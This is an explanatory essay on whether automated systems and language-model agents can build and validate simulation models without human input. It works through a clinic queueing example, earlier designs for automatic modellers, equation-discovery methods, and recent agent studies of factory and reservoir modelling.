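# Whether automated systems can build and validate simulation models without human input

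## The steps of building a simulation model, and what "without human input" means

A simulation model is a set of rules or equations that a computer runs to imitate how a real system behaves over time. Planners use one when they cannot experiment on the system itself, such as a working factory, a spreading epidemic, or a system nobody has built yet. They change something in the model, run it, and see what would probably happen. In *DEVS Today*, the systems theorist Bernard Zeigler describes a model as a set of instructions for generating data comparable to what one could observe in the real system.

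Building such a model has usually taken an expert. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, name modelling effort, licence costs and scarce expertise as recurrent barriers, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. They also cite an expert panel that in 2025 still thought it would be one to two decades before a system could automatically build a model and run the experiments needed to answer a question. In their own tests, an AI system built acceptable models of factory lines in most attempts, typically in about two minutes and without human help. Whether the panel was too cautious depends a good deal on what counts as building a model and on what people had prepared before the system started.

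### A clinic with one clinician

Suppose we want to know how long a patient spends at a walk-in clinic with one clinician. Patients arrive at random, at an average of four an hour. Consultations average 12 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so short ones are more common than long ones, and knowing how long a consultation has already lasted doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. Patients are seen in order of arrival, nobody leaves before being seen, and the clinic never closes.

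A discrete-event simulation estimates how long patients stay by keeping a clock and a list of coming events. The program draws a random gap before each arrival and a random length for each consultation, then moves the clock straight from one event to the next. Suppose the first patient arrives at minute 0 for a 20-minute consultation, and the second arrives at minute 9 for a 6-minute one. The second patient waits 11 minutes and leaves at minute 26. After about 100,000 patients, the program averages their stays.

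The clinic is simple enough to solve by hand as well. Four patients an hour at 12 minutes each make 48 minutes of work in every 60, so the clinician is busy 80% of the time. For the stay, let W be its average length in minutes and L the average number of patients in the clinic. A new arrival finds L patients there on average. Each of them still needs 12 minutes on average, including the one with the clinician, since the elapsed time gives no hint of the rest. Then the new arrival needs 12 minutes too:

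W = 12L + 12

One patient arrives every 15 minutes on average and stays for W minutes, so L = W/15 patients are present on average. Substituting this into the first equation gives W = 0.8W + 12, so W = 60. Patients spend an hour in the clinic on average, including 48 minutes of waiting.

If the clinician takes a lunch break or a nurse sees some of the patients, the algebra gets much harder or stops working, while a program needs only another rule. The hand calculation also gives a long-run average. The average wait would be shorter than 48 minutes in a clinic that opened every morning with an empty waiting room, and whether that matters depends on what someone wants to know.

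### From the question to a model in use

Textbooks divide the work in different ways. Eight steps cover it, and the clinic can stand for the rest.

1. Question. The manager asks how long patients spend in the clinic on average, and needs the answer to within five minutes.
2. Abstraction. The modeller decides which parts and details to keep. Arrivals, the queue and consultations stay in; the car park, the diagnoses and the clinician's tiredness go.
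3. Formalisation. The modeller writes this choice in a language with exact meaning: exponential gaps between arrivals, exponential consultations, first come, first served.
4. Program. Somebody turns the formal rules into code.
5. Verification. The modeller checks that the program does what the formal model says. With four arrivals an hour and 12-minute consultations, its average stay should settle near 60 minutes.
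6. Calibration. The modeller sets the free parameters, here the two averages, so that the output matches measurements from the clinic.
7. Validation. The modeller checks that the model is accurate enough about the real clinic for the manager's question, for instance against stays that someone timed with a watch.
8. Use. The manager changes something in the model and acts on the result.

Modellers repeat these steps, and not always in order. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent (2015) explains that they usually develop several versions before one is satisfactory, and that the model must be verified and validated again after every change. He also defines validity relative to a model's purpose. If a model is meant to answer several questions, its validity has to be established for each one, and success under many conditions does not guarantee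 success under the rest. The clinic model might estimate the average stay accurately and still be useless for deciding how many chairs the waiting room needs on a Monday morning.

### Four objects and two relations

Zeigler, Muzy and Yilmaz (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence in Modeling and Simulation*, define the field's basic terms. The source system is the real or planned system that the model represents, here the clinic with its staff and patients. The model is the set of rules. The simulator executes those rules and may be one computer, a network of computers or, more abstractly, an algorithm. Separating the model from the simulator is useful in practice because one simulator can run thousands of models, and its makers need to test it only once for the whole class of models.

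The fourth object, the experimental frame, states the conditions, inputs and measurements for using the model to answer a question. It turns the purpose of a project into something a computer can carry out. Zeigler, Muzy and Yilmaz give it four parts. For the clinic, the input part would specify random arrivals at a rate of four an hour. The control part would define how a run begins and ends, for example by starting with an empty room and stopping after 100,000 patients. The metrics would be the average stay and the share of time the clinician is busy, and the analysis part would specify how to draw a conclusion from those figures. A different question about the same clinic needs its own frame, so a study of the heating bill would record when the door opens and ignore the queue.

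Two relations connect these objects. One is validity, which links the model to the source system within a frame. In its most basic form, replicative validity, the model and the system agree within an acceptable tolerance in every experiment the frame allows. Without a frame and a tolerance, the word "valid" has no definite meaning. Zeigler, Muzy and Yilmaz point out that even a very detailed model can be badly wrong, because some of its detailed parts work differently from the real ones.

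Simulator correctness means that the simulator generates exactly the behaviour that the model's rules imply, given a starting state and inputs. One test is to run the same model on a second, trusted simulator and compare the results. Another is to simulate systems for which the answer is already known. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared their simulator, SimuLean, with 15 values from queueing theory, the branch of mathematics used to calculate the clinic's 60 minutes. Twelve of the values lay inside the 95% confidence interval of the simulated result, and the simulated results for the other three came within 0.5% of theory. This is good evidence that the simulator is correct, but not that a model of any factory is accurate, because a correct simulator also reproduces a model's errors.

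### Why building a model is harder than running one

Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim (2000), in *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts*, divide knowledge of a system into five levels and use a forest as their example. At level 0, the observation frame, the observer has only decided what to watch, with lightning, rain and wind as inputs and smoke as the output. Level 1 is a record of inputs and the outputs that followed. It may show thick smoke after one lightning strike and hardly any after an identical one. Level 2 adds the initial state, which explains the difference, since dry vegetation burns and moist vegetation soon stops burning.

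At level 3 the observer also knows how one state turns into the next. A lightning bolt that hits a wet forest starts no major fire but dries the vegetation, so a second bolt sets it on fire. In a forest that has already burnt, the second bolt does nothing. At level 4 the observer describes the forest as coupled components, here patches of ground whose outputs are inputs to neighbouring patches.

Going down these levels is mechanical. Anyone who has the components and their couplings can work out the state changes, and from those the behaviour. Running a simulation does the same thing. Strictly speaking, it yields no new knowledge, because the description already implied the result, but the result can still surprise people. Few would guess from "four an hour" and "12 minutes" that patients wait 48 minutes.

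Going up is a different kind of task because many structures can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the data show only that four patients an hour arrive at a clinic and stay for 60 minutes on average. One clinician who takes an average of 12 minutes per patient would fit, and so would two clinicians who share a queue and take an average of 23.4 minutes. Anyone who picks one of the two adds something not in the data. Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim call this direction systems inference, and say that simulation practitioners usually call it model construction.

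Computers have gone down the levels without human help for as long as people have run simulations on them. To go up, an automated system needs information, which can come from more measurements, a person who answers a question, or a library of parts that a person wrote. Since language models arrived, it can also come from the text they were trained on.

### What a language-model agent is

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that produces text in reply to text. On its own it can write a clinic simulation but cannot run it. A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as a code editor and a simulator. *Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the order of steps in advance, from agents, in which the language model chooses what to do next.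 An agent uses tools in a loop, taking the result of each action into account in the next.

The software that keeps this loop going is the agent's harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Given the clinic, the language model might reply with a Python program. The harness runs the program and sends back an error message, the model replies with a correction, the harness runs it again, and so on until the model delivers a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost. A success rate therefore belongs to a language model and a harness together, and the same model may do better or worse with other tools. (Researchers also speak of an evaluation harness, which is separate software that sets the tasks and scores the results.)

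### Four senses of "without human input"

People can put information into a simulation model at several points, and a claim that a system works without human input may refer to any one of them. A system that gets no help while it runs can still depend on people for its components, tests and purpose.

Most readers will first take "without human input" to mean that nobody answers questions, repairs code or approves intermediate results between the start of the run and the finished model. Some earlier projects did not meet this standard. According to Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, Monks and colleagues needed 22 and 31 rounds of expert guidance to rebuild two published healthcare models with a language model, and Schmitt and colleagues required two human checkpoints in their procedure. In the factory study, each run began in a fresh session with the task text as the only message. No agent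 asked a question and nobody stepped in. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the main model in the study, produced an acceptable simulation model in 93 of 108 attempts on 18 tasks.

However, it did so with parts that people had written. SimuLean comes with sources, queues, machines, vehicles and shift calendars, which its developers had already tested. An agent modelling the clinic with such a library would place a source, a queue and a server, connect them and enter two averages; the parts already provide much of the abstraction. So the second sense is that the system works with no human-written component library or template. For six of the tasks, the researchers also had the agent write the model from scratch in SimPy, a general-purpose Python library that handles the event clock but has no factory equipment. This comes closer to the second sense, but no agent fully meets it, since people also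 wrote Python and language models have learnt from a great deal of human simulation code. A workable test is whether anybody supplied components or a template for the kind of system being modelled.

Building a model also involves deciding whether it is good enough. In the factory study, the researchers set the standard before the runs began. They wrote a reference model for each task and required the agent's model to agree with it within 5% for throughput and for the share of time machines were busy, and within 15% for waiting times and queue contents. "Valid" in that study means agreement with the researchers' model, and they leave validation against a real plant to the human modeller. A system without a human-set acceptance threshold or test would have to choose both the comparison and the margin. For example, a clinic program that put the average wait at 54 minutes instead of 48 would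 pass with a margin of 15% and fail with one of 5%. The right margin depends on what the manager will do with the answer, so it can't be determined from the code or the data.

Sargent wants the required accuracy set before development starts or very early in it, and he notes that little attention has been given to how to find the minimum accuracy needed. He also thinks it is usually better for the model's users or an independent third party to judge its validity than for the team that built it. An automated system that sets its own accuracy threshold is in the same position as that team, and if it sets the threshold after seeing the model's output, it can pass any model.

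In the last and most demanding sense, no human sets the model's purpose. A system that met it would decide for itself that the clinic's waiting times deserve a model and the heating does not, though a clinic manager might not want it to. The agents in the factory study did not come close to this, and nobody asked them to. Each task named the elements to measure, and the researchers wrote that "the modeller owns the question and the decision". Anthropic likewise describes agents as starting from a person's command or a conversation with a person. In 2009, Zeigler, Muzy and Yilmaz asked whether all of modelling and simulation could be automated into a single artificial modeller, but even they had the human modeller's objectives drive the choice of experimental frames.

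## Earlier designs for an automatic modeller

Few people are expert in all three of modelling formalisms, simulation methods and the subject being modelled, so Zeigler and colleagues asked whether one autonomous program could do all of a modeller's work. Researchers had been automating parts of that work since the 1980s, mostly with programs that assembled models from stored parts, and others had written programs that searched measurements for equations. All of these programs built models from something they were given, so a good way to compare them is by where the structure of the finished model came from.

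### The artificial modeller of 2009

Zeigler and colleagues start with a list of functions. A sensor collects data and a memory stores them. A model generator uses the stored data to build models that belong to the current experimental frame. A model evaluator validates the models by retrieving them from memory, combining them where necessary, having a simulator run the result and comparing the output with the data. Another simulator runs accepted models to predict the effects of an action, a planner chooses an action, and a motor carries it out. In 2009 the high-level management of these functions was "under exclusively human control", and the artificial modeller would take that over as well.

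Their architecture has two stores of models. The long-term store holds models that are not currently running. When a question comes up, the program selects a model that suits the experimental frame, validates it and uses it for forecasts or long-range decisions. Working memory holds models that are ready to run while the program is acting. The program selects these by a pragmatic frame, which describes the intended use of the running model. These models must be simple because they usually have to give an answer before a deadline.

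A clinic could use both. A manager deciding whether to hire a nurse would want a detailed model from the long-term store and could wait all night for the result. A receptionist telling the next patient how long the wait will be needs an answer in seconds. If the quick forecasts keep coming out wrong on Monday mornings, this prompts the program to build a new model for the long-term store.

Motivations from outside the modelling component would determine which experimental frames the program considers and which models it validates. Zeigler and colleagues take this arrangement from a theory that the human mind is a large set of specialised modules. In their version, one module generates beliefs (the models), another evaluates them, and others supply desires.

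Zeigler and colleagues also thought that a program with the full ability of a human modeller would need models of minds, including its own. Their example is a baseball game from June 2007. A runner on second base expected the catcher to throw to first, which would have given him time to score. The catcher threw to third instead and caught him off the base. They read this as a contest between the runner's model of the catcher and the catcher's model of the runner, which included the runner's model of the catcher. In principle the nesting never ends, but they suggest that a program need only go deep enough to predict the other party reliably.

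Zeigler and colleagues proposed this design but report no test of it, and they say that putting it into practice poses numerous challenges to AI. The store of models is the part with the longest history.

### A tree of variants and a store of parts

The store combines a System Entity Structure, which Zeigler first presented in 1984, with a Model Base. The System Entity Structure is a tree that describes a family of models. The Model Base contains working components for the parts named in the tree.

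In the clinic example, the top of the tree is the entity "clinic", where an entity is any real or imagined thing. Below it are the aspects, which are different ways of dividing the entity into parts. A patient-flow aspect divides the clinic into arrivals, a queue and clinicians. A building aspect, used for the question about the heating bill, divides it into a door and a heater. Each aspect also specifies how its parts connect. For example, patients who leave the arrivals component enter the queue.

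Some parts come in variants, which the tree records as specialisations. Arrivals can be random or by appointment, and the queue can be first come, first served or most urgent first. The door can be sliding or hinged, and the heater can be gas, electric or a heat pump. The one to four clinicians form a multi-aspect, which is a group of parts of the same kind.

This small tree contains 22 models. Choices about parts that appear together multiply, so patient flow gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 models and the building gives 2 × 3 = 6. Each model uses only one of these two aspects, so the total is their sum. The Model Base needs just ten components for all 22 models: two kinds of arrivals, two queues, one clinician, two doors and three heaters.

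Pruning means making the choices until one model is left. The manager's question about the average stay determines the choice of the patient-flow aspect, which leaves 16 models. Choosing random arrivals leaves eight, choosing first-come, first-served order leaves four, and choosing a single clinician leaves one. The program then fetches the three components from the Model Base, connects them as the aspect specifies and passes the result to a simulator. The finished clinic model behaves like a single component, with patients going in and coming out, so it can also be stored in the Model Base and used in a model of a hospital.

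Zeigler and colleagues describe an interface in which the user specifies a model by typing a short phrase such as "build car quickly". But a user may also want to compare many variants. Ten parts with three variants each need only 30 stored components and give 59,049 models. Pawletta proposes describing the variants in a tree and generating the models from it, instead of the more obvious approach of putting every variant into one big model with variation points. *Model Generation for Multiple Simulators Using SES/MB and FMI*, by Folkerts, Pawletta and Deatcu, describes Python software that automatically runs experiments with different structures and parameter values in several simulators. Folkerts lists the software's parts in *Python-Based eSES/MB Infrastructure*. They include an editor for the tree, a model builder and a program that controls the experiments. Once somebody has written the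 tree and the components and specified the experiments, the software can do the rest without anyone present.

The method cannot produce a component that nobody has stored. Suppose some patients give up after half an hour and go home, but neither queue in the Model Base includes this behaviour. The program can run all 16 patient-flow models against the clinic's records and find the best one, but all 16 are wrong because they omit patients who leave. Somebody has to notice the problem, write a queue that patients can leave, and add it to the tree. The patient-flow aspect then gives 24 models, including eight in which patients can give up.

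A stored component that is right in one model can also be wrong in another. Zeigler and colleagues warn that a model is reusable only as far as its original assumptions are consistent with the new application. *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication*, a 2024 research roadmap by Uhrmacher, Frazier and colleagues, gives the example of a model whose parameters were calibrated on the assumption that the concentration of a substance is constant. If that model is connected to another that produces the substance, the calibration no longer holds, even though the two may be compatible as software.

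People also have to share their models before anyone can reuse them. Uhrmacher and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 20% of publications on agent-based models made the model available in 2018, although the share was rising. Biology does better, with around 2,500 models in the BioModels repository. Curators have checked whether the published results could be reproduced for more than 1,000 of them.

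*A Model-Based Approach for Component Simulation Development* (Benjamin, Delen and colleagues, 2000) describes a related system, MODELSIM. An analyst diagrams a process using a library of generic steps, such as transporting or assembling something, and MODELSIM generates simulation code from the specification. It also helps verify the model by checking it against rules for completeness and consistency. The analyst still has to work out what the client wants to know, where the model's boundaries lie and how much detail it needs. The user validates the result with help from experts who know the real system. Benjamin and colleagues had studied how analysts decide which objects go into a model and what role each one plays. They found the reasoning "rather unstructured and hence difficult to make explicit", so a programmer trying to automate that step in 2000 would have had no clear procedure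 to follow.

### Finding components by their activity

Zeigler and colleagues also proposed a way for a program to find a system's components by observing their activity. They reason that a modelling program that has just started has no information about what its data mean, so it can use only regularities that don't depend on meaning, such as repeating patterns. Their method relies on the fact that in a system with many parts, some are active at any given moment while others are inactive. Neuroscientists already use this when they scan people listening to words or music to see which regions of the brain respond.

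The program would track the activity of each part and work out where it arises and how it passes from one part to another. The result is a graph, with parts as nodes and paths of activity as arrows, that can serve as a first draft of a model. The program records a change as activity only if it is at least as large as a set threshold, called a quantum. Suppose a power meter in the clinic's consulting room reads 100, 103, 101, 160, 158 and 102 watts. With a quantum of 10 watts, the program records two events, the jump to 160 and the fall to 102, which probably mark the start and end of a consultation. With a quantum of 2 watts it records five events, most of them noise, and with 100 watts it records none.

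Zeigler and colleagues suggest finding the best resolution with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its most successful candidates. Which resolution is best depends on the modelling objective, which a person has to supply. For validation, the program would run the draft model, extract its pattern of activity and compare it with the real system's.

A match would be weaker evidence than it sounds. If the clinic's pharmacy gets busy shortly after the consulting room, patients may be walking from one to the other, or both rooms may simply follow the same timetable. An arrow between them would be correct only in the first case, but the activity record might look the same in both. Zeigler and colleagues acknowledge a different difficulty, that of obtaining the record. Brain scans work because each active region consumes its own energy. In a computer with a single power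 supply, energy use doesn't show which components are working, and they say that tracking activity by other means still needs new concepts. They report no trial of the proposal.

### Finding equations in measurements

Programs that search for equations have achieved more, partly because someone has already chosen and measured the variables. The program then looks for equations that reproduce the measurements.

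Symbolic regression uses genetic programming to find formulas that fit the data. The program generates many formulas, keeps those that fit best, recombines and changes them, and repeats. Uhrmacher and colleagues note that the search takes a lot of computing and is prone to overfitting, where a formula can match chance variation in the data as well as the pattern.

Sparse regression restricts the search by assuming that only a few terms govern how a system changes. The best-known method is SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics", which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016. A small example shows the steps. Suppose a biologist measures a yeast culture, with x as the number of cells in thousands, and also works out how fast it is growing, in thousands of cells an hour:

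| x | Growth per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |

The biologist gives the program a library of possible terms: a constant, x, x² and x³. Regression finds the combination that fits the measurements best, which here is

growth = x − 0.1x²

The constant and the x³ term get a coefficient of zero. With real, noisy measurements they would get small coefficients instead. SINDy therefore drops every term whose coefficient is below a threshold in absolute value, fits the remaining terms again and repeats this until no more drop out. A threshold of 0.2 would be too high here, because the program would delete the x² term, which slows growth as the culture gets crowded.

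The library matters even more. Suppose the biologist had offered only a constant and x. The best fit would then be 1.25 + 0.1x, and the program would report that a culture grows faster as it gets bigger. At 10,000 cells, where growth actually stops, this equation predicts another 2,250 cells an hour. Like the clinic's Model Base with its two patient queues, the program can show that everything in its library fits badly, but it can't supply the missing term.

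Brunton and his colleagues tested SINDy on simulated data from the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations, and it recovered the right terms. This was a fair test of the search, but a favourable one, because the true equations consist of simple products of the variables and the library contained them. Uhrmacher and colleagues report a version for biochemistry whose library contains candidate reaction components, which it considers both singly and in combination. Another version uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how uncertain the result is.

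PRET, which Elizabeth Bradley and her colleagues developed from the 1990s on, reasoned about candidate equations before fitting them. If a system oscillated, PRET did not need to estimate any parameters to reject all candidates that could not oscillate. Bradley's group used it to model physical systems such as a driven pendulum. PRET automated much of the search and the comparison with data, but users still supplied the observations, any hypotheses they had about the physics, and the tolerance within which a model had to match.

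Inductive process modelling, which Pat Langley and colleagues introduced in 2002, builds models from larger pieces than single terms. People write a library of generic processes, such as growth or predation, each with its own fragment of an equation. They also specify which things in the data can take part, for example which species is the predator. The program tries combinations of processes, fits their parameters and keeps the models that come closest to the measurements. Langley's group demonstrated it on population dynamics. An ecologist can read and challenge the resulting model more easily than a bare equation because each term belongs to a named process. However, writing the library takes more knowledge than listing single terms. A language-model agent can write new candidate terms or processes itself, so it is less limited by what people put in the library.

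### Agents before language models

By the 2000s many simulation researchers were working with software agents, programs that perceive their surroundings and pursue a goal on behalf of a person or another program. The word "agent" came to cover several different things. In *A Systematic View of Agent-supported Simulation*, Ören, Yilmaz and Ghasem-Aghaee sort them by what the agent does.

In agent simulation, the agents are part of the system that the model represents, like a simulated patient who gets tired of waiting and goes home. In agent-based simulation, an agent works on the model during the run, generating its behaviour or monitoring it. It might switch to a different model of the clinic when the waiting room fills up. (Ören and colleagues note that people also use "agent-based simulation" for models that have agents in them.) In agent-supported simulation, an agent helps with the study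 itself, for example by composing the model, estimating parameters or designing experiments. An automatic modeller would belong in this last group. People often confuse simulations that contain agents with simulations that agents help to build, but human modellers may have done all the work on a simulation full of intelligent agents, and an automated system can build a model that has none, such as one of a conveyor belt.

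Ören and colleagues list what an agent could do for each element of a simulation study. The tasks include generating goals and formulating hypotheses, so in principle a machine could even choose the question. The system they describe for managing experiments is more modest. One agent asks the user for the information it needs, checks the answers and chooses the experimental design that best suits the user's objective. Another translates the design into code, collects the results and sends them to statistical software. The earlier work they list consists mostly of separate aids, such as programs that explain results or help with verification, and they present no agent that carried out a whole study.

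### What the field expected in 2024 and 2025

Ten years later, Uhrmacher and colleagues still found that automation had "merely targeted individual steps" of a simulation study. Their explanation, similar to what the developers of MODELSIM had noticed, is that most of the necessary knowledge consists of assumptions in the heads of modellers and subject experts, and that nobody understands very well how these people think when they build a model. They list questions that no system could yet answer automatically, including when to refine a model further, when to reuse existing parts, and how to build a model from scratch when there are no data to fit.

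Their remedy is to record the knowledge in machine-readable form, including the purpose of each activity and the hypotheses behind it, so that machine-learning systems could learn from past studies. They acknowledge that modellers would have to do the annotating, and that the time saved later might not justify it. Generating artificial simulation studies as training material could avoid this problem. It was also hard to tell how much the existing tools helped, because the field lacked suitable benchmarks for measuring gains in productivity or reductions in error.

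Ehm, Pegden and colleagues (2025), in *Look to the Future! Simulation by 2050 and Beyond*, a panel paper for the Winter Simulation Conference, saw the obstacle as a lack of training data. They thought that a general AI tool for building models would need to learn from a massive collection of models and experiments with detailed descriptions, and that each modelling tool would need a separate collection. Most companies treat their models as trade secrets, so it is unclear where such collections would come from. The panel therefore expected slow progress on general tools, though progress might come sooner in narrow fields of application. It wrote that generative AI in 2025 could help with chores such as writing a script to read a spreadsheet, but could not build a simulation model or run the experiments needed to answer a specific question.

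The success rate in the factory study of 2026 makes this look too pessimistic, but the panel was considering a harder task. In one of its examples, the AI receives a 3D drawing of a factory and the company's planning and production records, and must build a model that can evaluate changes in demand or new products. In the factory study, people had already described the factory in writing.

The two papers differ most on the role of people. Uhrmacher and colleagues make keeping humans involved one of the main goals of automatic support, because most simulations exist for people to interpret and people may want to retain control even when a machine does much of the work. They set no date for full autonomy, whereas Ehm and colleagues expect that within about 25 years AI will build complete models from sketches, problem descriptions and company data, and will design and run the experiments "without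 human intervention".

The panel paper isn't entirely consistent on this point. Elsewhere, Ehm and colleagues describe simulation engineers in 2050 concentrating on conceptual work, which would leave people in charge of abstraction, and they say that current systems for generating formal models with language models need expert oversight. They also expect AI-driven models to become harder to explain as they grow more complex, which may reduce people's trust in simulation, so they call for new standards of validation.

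## Setting the question and choosing what to leave out

Whether a model leaves out too much depends on what someone wants to know. *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation Models* (Zeigler and Sarjoughian, 2002) describes two questions about fires in the same landscape. A crew fighting a fire wants a detailed map of where it will be in about five hours, so the model must start from the actual fuel, wind and terrain. A planner who wants to keep future fires away from houses can use a coarser model of a larger area, but has to run it with many combinations of lightning, wind and rain. The planner may only need to know whether the fire reached the houses in each run.

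Zeigler and Sarjoughian point out that a more restrictive experimental frame makes it easier to find a valid model, because the model could go wrong in fewer experiments and measurements.

### When a simplification keeps the answer

One way to justify a simplification is to show that it is a homomorphism, a correspondence between the states of two systems that survives every transition and gives the same outputs. Suppose a detailed clinic model keeps a list of everyone in the building by name, and a simple model keeps only the number of people. Counting the names turns any detailed state into a simple one. When a patient arrives, the detailed model adds a name and the simple model adds 1, so the count still agrees with the list. The same holds when a patient leaves. With s for the detailed state, x for an event and h for the counting rule:

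h(next(s, x)) = next′(h(s), x)

Here next and next′ are the transition rules of the detailed and the simple model. The outputs, which depend on the question, must also agree. If the manager wants to know how many patients are in the building, both models produce the same count at every moment. But the manager can't use the simple model to find out which patient has waited longest, because it omits their names.

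When events happen by chance, their probabilities must correspond too, and a sensible-looking simplification can fail to meet this requirement. Suppose 75% of the clinic's patients need 6 minutes on average and 25% need 30, with exponentially distributed consultation times for each type. The overall average is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 30 = 12 minutes, so merging the two types into one with that average gives the clinic of the earlier example. The merger is not a homomorphism, because a short-type consultation has a 15% chance of ending within the next minute and a long-type one has a 3% chance, while the merged model gives both 8%.

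For some questions this does no harm. The clinician is busy 80% of the time in both models, because the average workload is the same. The average wait is a different matter. Call it Q. A new patient waits for everyone already in the queue and for the rest of the consultation under way. On average Q/15 patients are queueing and each needs 12 minutes, which makes 0.8Q. During a consultation of s minutes, the time left falls steadily from s to 0, which adds up to s²/2. One consultation begins every 15 minutes on average, so over the whole day the time left averages M/30, where M is the average of s². Patients who arrive at random find the clinic in its average state, and therefore

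Q = 0.8Q + M/30, so Q = M/6

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, Q = λM / (2(1 − ρ)), with the clinic's numbers in it. Here λ is the arrival rate, M is the average squared consultation length, and ρ is the share of time the clinician is busy. For an exponential distribution with mean m, the average square is 2m². M is therefore 0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 1,800 = 504 for the two types together and 288 for the merged type. If every consultation took exactly 12 minutes, M would be 144.

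| Consultations | Average length | Clinician busy | M | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 6 and 30 minutes | 12 min | 80% | 504 | 84 min |
| One exponential type | 12 min | 80% | 288 | 48 min |
| Always exactly 12 minutes | 12 min | 80% | 144 | 24 min |

The merged model exactly matches how busy the clinician is, but its estimate of the wait is off by 36 minutes, and the manager wanted an answer accurate to within five minutes. Comparing the model with the clinician's timesheet would not reveal the error.

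The simplification removed the spread of consultation lengths. A model with a single type of patient and the original spread would also give 84 minutes, so we don't need the labels "short" and "long" for this question. We do need them if the manager asks about having the receptionist send short cases in first. Queueing theory gives an average wait of 24 minutes for short cases and 120 for long ones under that policy, which a model without labels can't represent.

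### What an agent does with an incomplete request

A request for a model of a clinic with four arrivals an hour and 12-minute consultations fits every row of the table. An agent has to fill in the missing details, and each choice yields a program that runs. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a harder setting, the flow of oil and water through underground rock.

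JutulGPT is an agent that combines OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a reservoir simulator called JutulDarcy. It reads a request and looks for missing choices. It then searches the simulator's documentation and examples, writes code, runs it and uses any error messages to revise it. Where the request leaves something open, the agent either asks the user or makes an assumption and logs it. It stops when the simulation runs to completion and it finds no remaining ambiguity.

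Lie and colleagues treat a completed run as certifying that the model is physically valid. Their simulator, JutulDarcy, finishes a run only if the mass-balance errors are below set tolerances and the equation solver has converged. This check is stricter than most programs provide, since a model that lost water without accounting for it would never finish. But a run can also finish when the model is physically valid and represents the wrong reservoir.

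They report four case studies. In the simplest, the agent only had to summarise the kinds of well that the simulator offers. In another, a user wanted two simulations of water pushing oil across a square of rock, one favourable and one unfavourable. The two differ in how easily water flows compared with oil. At one stage the agent wrongly described thin water displacing thicker oil as the favourable case. It is the unfavourable one, because thin water tends to run past the oil. The agent's final explanation was correct. The simulator could not have revealed the error, because both arrangements obey the laws of physics and only the labels would have been wrong.

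The main test was a three-dimensional reservoir of 300,000 cells, with four wells injecting water and three producing oil over ten years. The user left many details open, told the agent to consult on important decisions and asked it to state all its assumptions. Before writing any code, the agent asked about the porosity of the rock, the viscosity and density of the fluids, the starting conditions and the wells, and proposed a default for each, with a reason. The user accepted some proposals and replaced others, including constant porosity, so both the agent and the user shaped the finished abstraction.

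For the last case study, the agent described the finished reservoir model in three texts: a detailed prompt for reproducing it, a technical report with equations, and a journal-style paragraph. Three fresh agents then each had to rebuild the model from one of the texts without help. The rebuilt models all ran and behaved plausibly, but each differed from the original.

The agent with the detailed prompt came closest. It used the prescribed random seed but drew the numbers in a different order, so individual cells got different properties. This probably mattered little here because neighbouring cells were unrelated. In rock with connected channels, it could have changed where the water went.

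The technical report did not state how the fluids' density changes with pressure. The agent working from it assumed constant density, whereas the original model let the fluids compress. In the rebuilt model, water sank quickly below the oil and ran along the bottom layer, while in the original the two stayed more mixed.

The fluids in the original model were compressible because the agent had called a simulator function with that default. Nobody had chosen this deliberately, so it never entered the agent's log of assumptions or the later report. The journal paragraph describing the model wrongly gives the densities as constant. The agent that rebuilt the reservoir from that paragraph also put the producing wells in different places and gave the rock a different shape, which changed how much oil the reservoir held and how much water the wells injected.

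The study used one reservoir and made one attempt per text, so it can show how models diverge but not how often. Models built by people also diverge. Lie and colleagues cite a benchmark on underground carbon dioxide storage in which 18 teams worked from an unusually detailed description. Choices the teams had not reported affected the results at least as much as the documented ones.

They suggest that an agent should keep a checklist of everything a simulator leaves to defaults, and either log each item or ask the user to confirm it. For a clinic built from library parts, the list might include an unlimited waiting room and patients who never leave before being seen. But like the Model Base, the list could cover only what somebody had already thought to include.

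### Drafting an abstraction with a language model

An AI agent bases its proposals partly on documentation and partly on what its language model learnt in training. The review *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* discusses where knowledge from training could help and where it could mislead. To build an agent-based model, the modeller has to decide which people or organisations to include and what rules they follow.

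*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) reviews 22 papers that describe an actual use of a language model, selected from a search of one database in March 2025. In 20 of them, the language model was part of the implementation, mostly supplying the simulated people's reasoning, decisions or conversation. The review mentions no paper that used one to formulate the problem or draft the conceptual model, so its discussion of those steps is based on the reviewers' own conversations, held roughly monthly from June 2024.

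A language model could summarise research from unfamiliar fields, collect goals and constraints from the people affected, and suggest rival explanations for the same behaviour. Rival explanations could be particularly useful for deciding what to leave out, since a modeller who thinks of only one structure has nothing to compare it with.

Their concerns differ from step to step. When formulating the problem, a language model may invent facts or limit the study to customary questions. When analysing the system, it may propose mechanisms that sound plausible but lack empirical support or reverse cause and effect. It may also miss minority perspectives, differences in power and subtle feedback. In conceptual modelling, it may propose a structure that reflects its training data rather than the particular system. For the clinic, it could easily propose the standard textbook queue, with one exponential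 type of patient, when there are really two types.

For these reasons, *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* recommends treating language models' suggestions about the system as provisional aids and checking them against literature, experts and the people concerned. It calls their contributions to validation exploratory because a fluent interpretation can hide a flaw in the simulation model. Some of its concerns about logical consistency may be out of date, since language models have improved much since early 2025. Its concern about local facts is more durable, because even a very capable language model can't determine that a quarter of this clinic's patients need half an hour unless somebody tells it or it gets the records.

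Neither the review nor the reservoir study had experts blindly compare abstractions by agents with those by human modellers. Such ratings would be useful, but I doubt they would settle the matter alone, because an expert could easily approve the merged clinic on paper.

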